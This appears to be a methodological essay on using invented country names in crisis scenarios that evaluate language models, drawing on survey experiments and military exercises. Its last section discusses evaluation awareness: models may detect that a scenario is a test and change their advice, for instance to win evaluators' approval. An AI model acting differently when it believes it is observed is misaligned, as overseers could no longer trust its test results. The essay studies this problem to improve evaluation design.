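The study can't separate ease of reading from memorization, since the models may have memorized some of these public benchmarks and lost that advantage when the names were replaced. The MuSR result still suggests that substitutes make a text little harder for models to read if they are used consistently and the text contains everything needed for the answer. Invented names such as Corrin and Tessara probably interfere even less than tags, because they read like ordinary names. If so, country knowledge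 is a larger concern for a crisis designer than ease of reading.

### What readers assume about an unnamed country

Readers still have beliefs about a country when its name is removed. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that would have a nuclear bomb within six months. The text said the country either was or was not a democracy. Readers said whether they would support using force against it and answered questions about ten things that the shortest version of the text did not mention, including the country's region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and ties with the United States.

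The word "democracy" changed the answers to all ten questions. Readers thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States, and less likely to have large oil reserves. The questions were about the situation ten years earlier, so that readers would be unlikely to treat these features as results of democracy. Readers filled gaps in the scenario with what they knew about real democracies. Some were asked to think of the situation in general terms and not of a country in the news, but they made much the same inferences.

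A language model has learned such associations from text, so it presumably fills gaps in a similar way, though the survey tested only people. In a crisis test, the model, the grader and the designer may therefore each fill in different details about the same country. A model might advise Blue to call on its allies because Blue is a democracy and democracies usually have them, while a grader who pictures an isolated Blue takes off a point, even though neither has made a strategic error.

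Dafoe and colleagues also tried something like a fact sheet, which in one version described the country's military strength, its trade and whether it had an alliance with the United States. This reduced the differences in what readers believed about alliances and trade, and about the closely related subjects of joint exercises and investment, but not about region, wealth, religion, race or oil. A fact sheet therefore controls only the facts it lists and closely related ones, so the designer has to think of everything that could affect the decision. But each added fact makes it more likely that the combination fits no plausible country.

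Their most successful version attributed the country's type of government to chance. Five years earlier, the country had been a fragile democracy with a popular president, and an officer shot at him. In one condition, the bullet hit his head, he died and the army took over. In the other, it hit his shoulder and the democracy survived. Because the type of government had depended on luck, readers had less reason to infer anything else about the country from it, and most of the differences in their other beliefs shrank.

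A second experiment used a dispute between the United States and China in the East China Sea. In the ordinary version, given to 705 Americans, some read only about the dispute and others also read that China had shot down an American military plane. Those who read about the shooting inferred that China had more hostile intentions. Another 731 Americans read that a Chinese plane making dangerous passes had either collided with the American plane or narrowly missed it. The collision and near-miss groups had similar beliefs about China's intentions, so a difference in their desire to retaliate was easier to attribute to the loss of the plane.

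Designers of altered-fact scenarios could borrow this idea. A player who reads that missile crews have orders to fire may also infer that the rival's leader wants a war, and may change its advice because of that. A designer could instead write two versions in which the leader has cancelled the order, with a storm delaying the message in only one. The crews are more dangerous in that version, but the leader's intentions are the same in both.

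### Whether real names change the result

The same concern led political scientists to test whether experiments on imaginary countries can be trusted. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues repeated three well-known survey experiments with different amounts of realism. In one, 4,462 Americans read a news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory that was about to produce a nuclear bomb, then said whether they preferred that the United States attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles. The nuclear attack always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional one had either a 90% or a 45% chance.

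In the experiment in *Abstraction in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2022), participants read a news report about a laboratory in Syria, Bolivia, an invented country called Malaguay or an unnamed foreign country. The researchers chose Syria because it fitted the story and Bolivia because it didn't. (The text of the news report in the paper's appendix has Ecuador instead of Bolivia.) Participants were more willing to choose the nuclear attack when the conventional one was less likely to work, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the countries.

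This is encouraging for designers of fictional crises, but it concerns differences between conditions, whereas a judgment score is a level. Suppose that 30% of readers prefer a nuclear attack on Syria when the nuclear and conventional options are equally likely to work, and 50% do when the conventional option is less likely to work. For Malaguay, the figures are 20% and 40%. The effect is 20 percentage points for both countries, but support for a nuclear attack on Malaguay is 10 points lower in each condition. A study of how a warning or a deadline changes a model's advice could probably use invented countries without much loss. But a score of 6.1 out of 10 with invented countries might not be the same with real ones. Shrivastava and colleagues compared real names with colours but did not grade the advice, so their results can't show whether the score would change.

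Names mattered more in an experiment on political endorsements with 4,039 participants. Participants opposed an immigration policy more when a politician from the other party supported it, and the effect was stronger with Donald Trump or Joe Biden than with an invented politician called Stephen Smith. Two real but little-known senators, Mike Rounds and Tom Carper, had about the same effect as Smith. Brutger and colleagues think this is because people already have firm views about famous politicians. By analogy, replacing Russia or China in a crisis scenario should change the results more than replacing a country players know little about.

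Adding background information weakened the effects in both experiments that varied it. In the nuclear experiment, readers of the longer report reacted less to the difference in the chances of success. In a trade experiment with 4,491 participants, the effect fell significantly when the extra details were relevant to the question, but not when they were filler. Readers of the longer texts were also less likely to remember the main fact. A fact sheet could likewise distract a player from the decisive sentence in a brief, so the versions being compared should be about the same length.

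The participants in these surveys were ordinary Americans who spent a few minutes on each story. National security officials and large language models have far more information about Syria, so real names might affect their answers more.

### Invented countries in military exercises

Military planners have used colours and invented countries for much longer than survey researchers have. Prussian officers played wargames with blue and red pieces in the nineteenth century. American planners in the early twentieth century wrote war plans against Orange (Japan) and Red (Britain). In NATO's exercise Able Archer 83, Blue fought Orange. The US Army has for years set training exercises in a version of the Caucasus with countries called Atropia, Ariana and Donovia.

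One reason to use invented countries is diplomatic, since an exercise that names a neighbour as the enemy may offend that neighbour or look like preparation for an attack, particularly if the papers leak. Invented countries also let the organizers run a realistic exercise without revealing what they know about a real army or how they plan to fight it. They can give the enemy whatever forces the trainees need to practise against, without objections that the real country lacks them. The same setting can be reused for years, even if governments and alliances change.

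Militaries use fictional country names to protect relations with other governments and keep plans secret. Neither purpose requires the players to be unaware of which country is meant. NATO officers in 1983 knew who Orange represented, and American soldiers can usually tell that Donovia resembles Russia. The names were never meant to keep experts from applying what they know about the real country, so their long military use is not evidence that they prevent recognition.

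The Army's published guides to its invented countries also show how to replace the knowledge a model would have of a real country. They are book-length fact sheets on the countries' politics, economies, societies and armed forces. But because the guides are public, a model may have trained on them.

### Whether a model notices that the crisis is invented

A brief about the fictional Corrin and Tessara can't be a request for help with a real crisis, and a capable model can infer that. If the model acts differently when it infers that it is being tested, its score may not predict how it would act in a real crisis. It might recommend restraint because it predicts that evaluators will reward caution, or take risks it would otherwise avoid because nobody can get hurt. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's sensitivity to signs of testing.

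*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models studied, the probe reached an AUC above 0.7 (0.5 is chance) at the best layer. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a prompt comes from a test, but this doesn't establish that the information affects the models' decisions. The paper also cites earlier work in which evaluation awareness appeared to increase with model size, which would make it a bigger problem for the strongest models.

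Another approach is to look for suspicion in what a model writes. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which examines what leads models to take unauthorized actions, used a language model to read a random sample of transcripts and judge whether the model in each one believed or suspected that it was in a test or an artificial scenario. The researchers then checked the positive results by hand and found that those for models other than Anthropic's Claude were false or ambiguous. Automated counts of suspicion therefore need checking, and a low count doesn't prove that a model took a scenario for real. The model may respond to signs that a scenario is artificial without mentioning them, just as it may recognize a historical case without saying so.

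Neither measurement compares real country names with fictional ones, so it is unknown how much invented names increase the chance that a model identifies a scenario as an exercise. The increase may be small in some cases. For example, a brief dated October 1962 is obviously an exercise whatever names it uses, because nobody needs advice on that crisis today. The Taiwan game by Lamparth and colleagues used real countries in a near-future setting, which was easier to mistake for a real request when the 2024 models played it, though its numbered options and experimental instructions would still have shown that it was an exercise.

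This is another reason to pair Cuba with an Iceland crisis set in 1962. If its partner were a present-day dispute between real countries, the model might treat the version with real names as a live request and the renamed one as a test. Suppose treating a prompt as a test lowers the score by 0.2 points. That would account for half of the partner's 0.4-point drop but none of Cuba's. The tester should therefore subtract only the other 0.2 points from Cuba's 1.3, which attributes 1.1 points to memorized analysis. Subtracting the full 0.4 would give 0.9.

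Human participants are less sensitive to such cues than researchers once feared. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers were trying to find. This didn't change the results. Brutger and colleagues likewise found no difference when they told readers that a situation was hypothetical. Players in a professional wargame also know that it is a game, and organizers accept that as a limit of the method. But the survey experiments measured only how people's answers changed between versions of a story. Language models, unlike people, have also gone through training that rewards particular kinds of answers, so showing similar results for them would take a separate experiment.

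A crisis designer could test whether invented names reveal that a crisis is not real by adding an explicit statement that it is an exercise to half of the briefs with real names and half of those with invented names. If the statement changes the model's advice only under real names, the invented names had probably already revealed that the crisis was not real. If the statement changes nothing under either set of names, the model may give the same advice in tests as elsewhere, or it may have taken every version for a test from the start.
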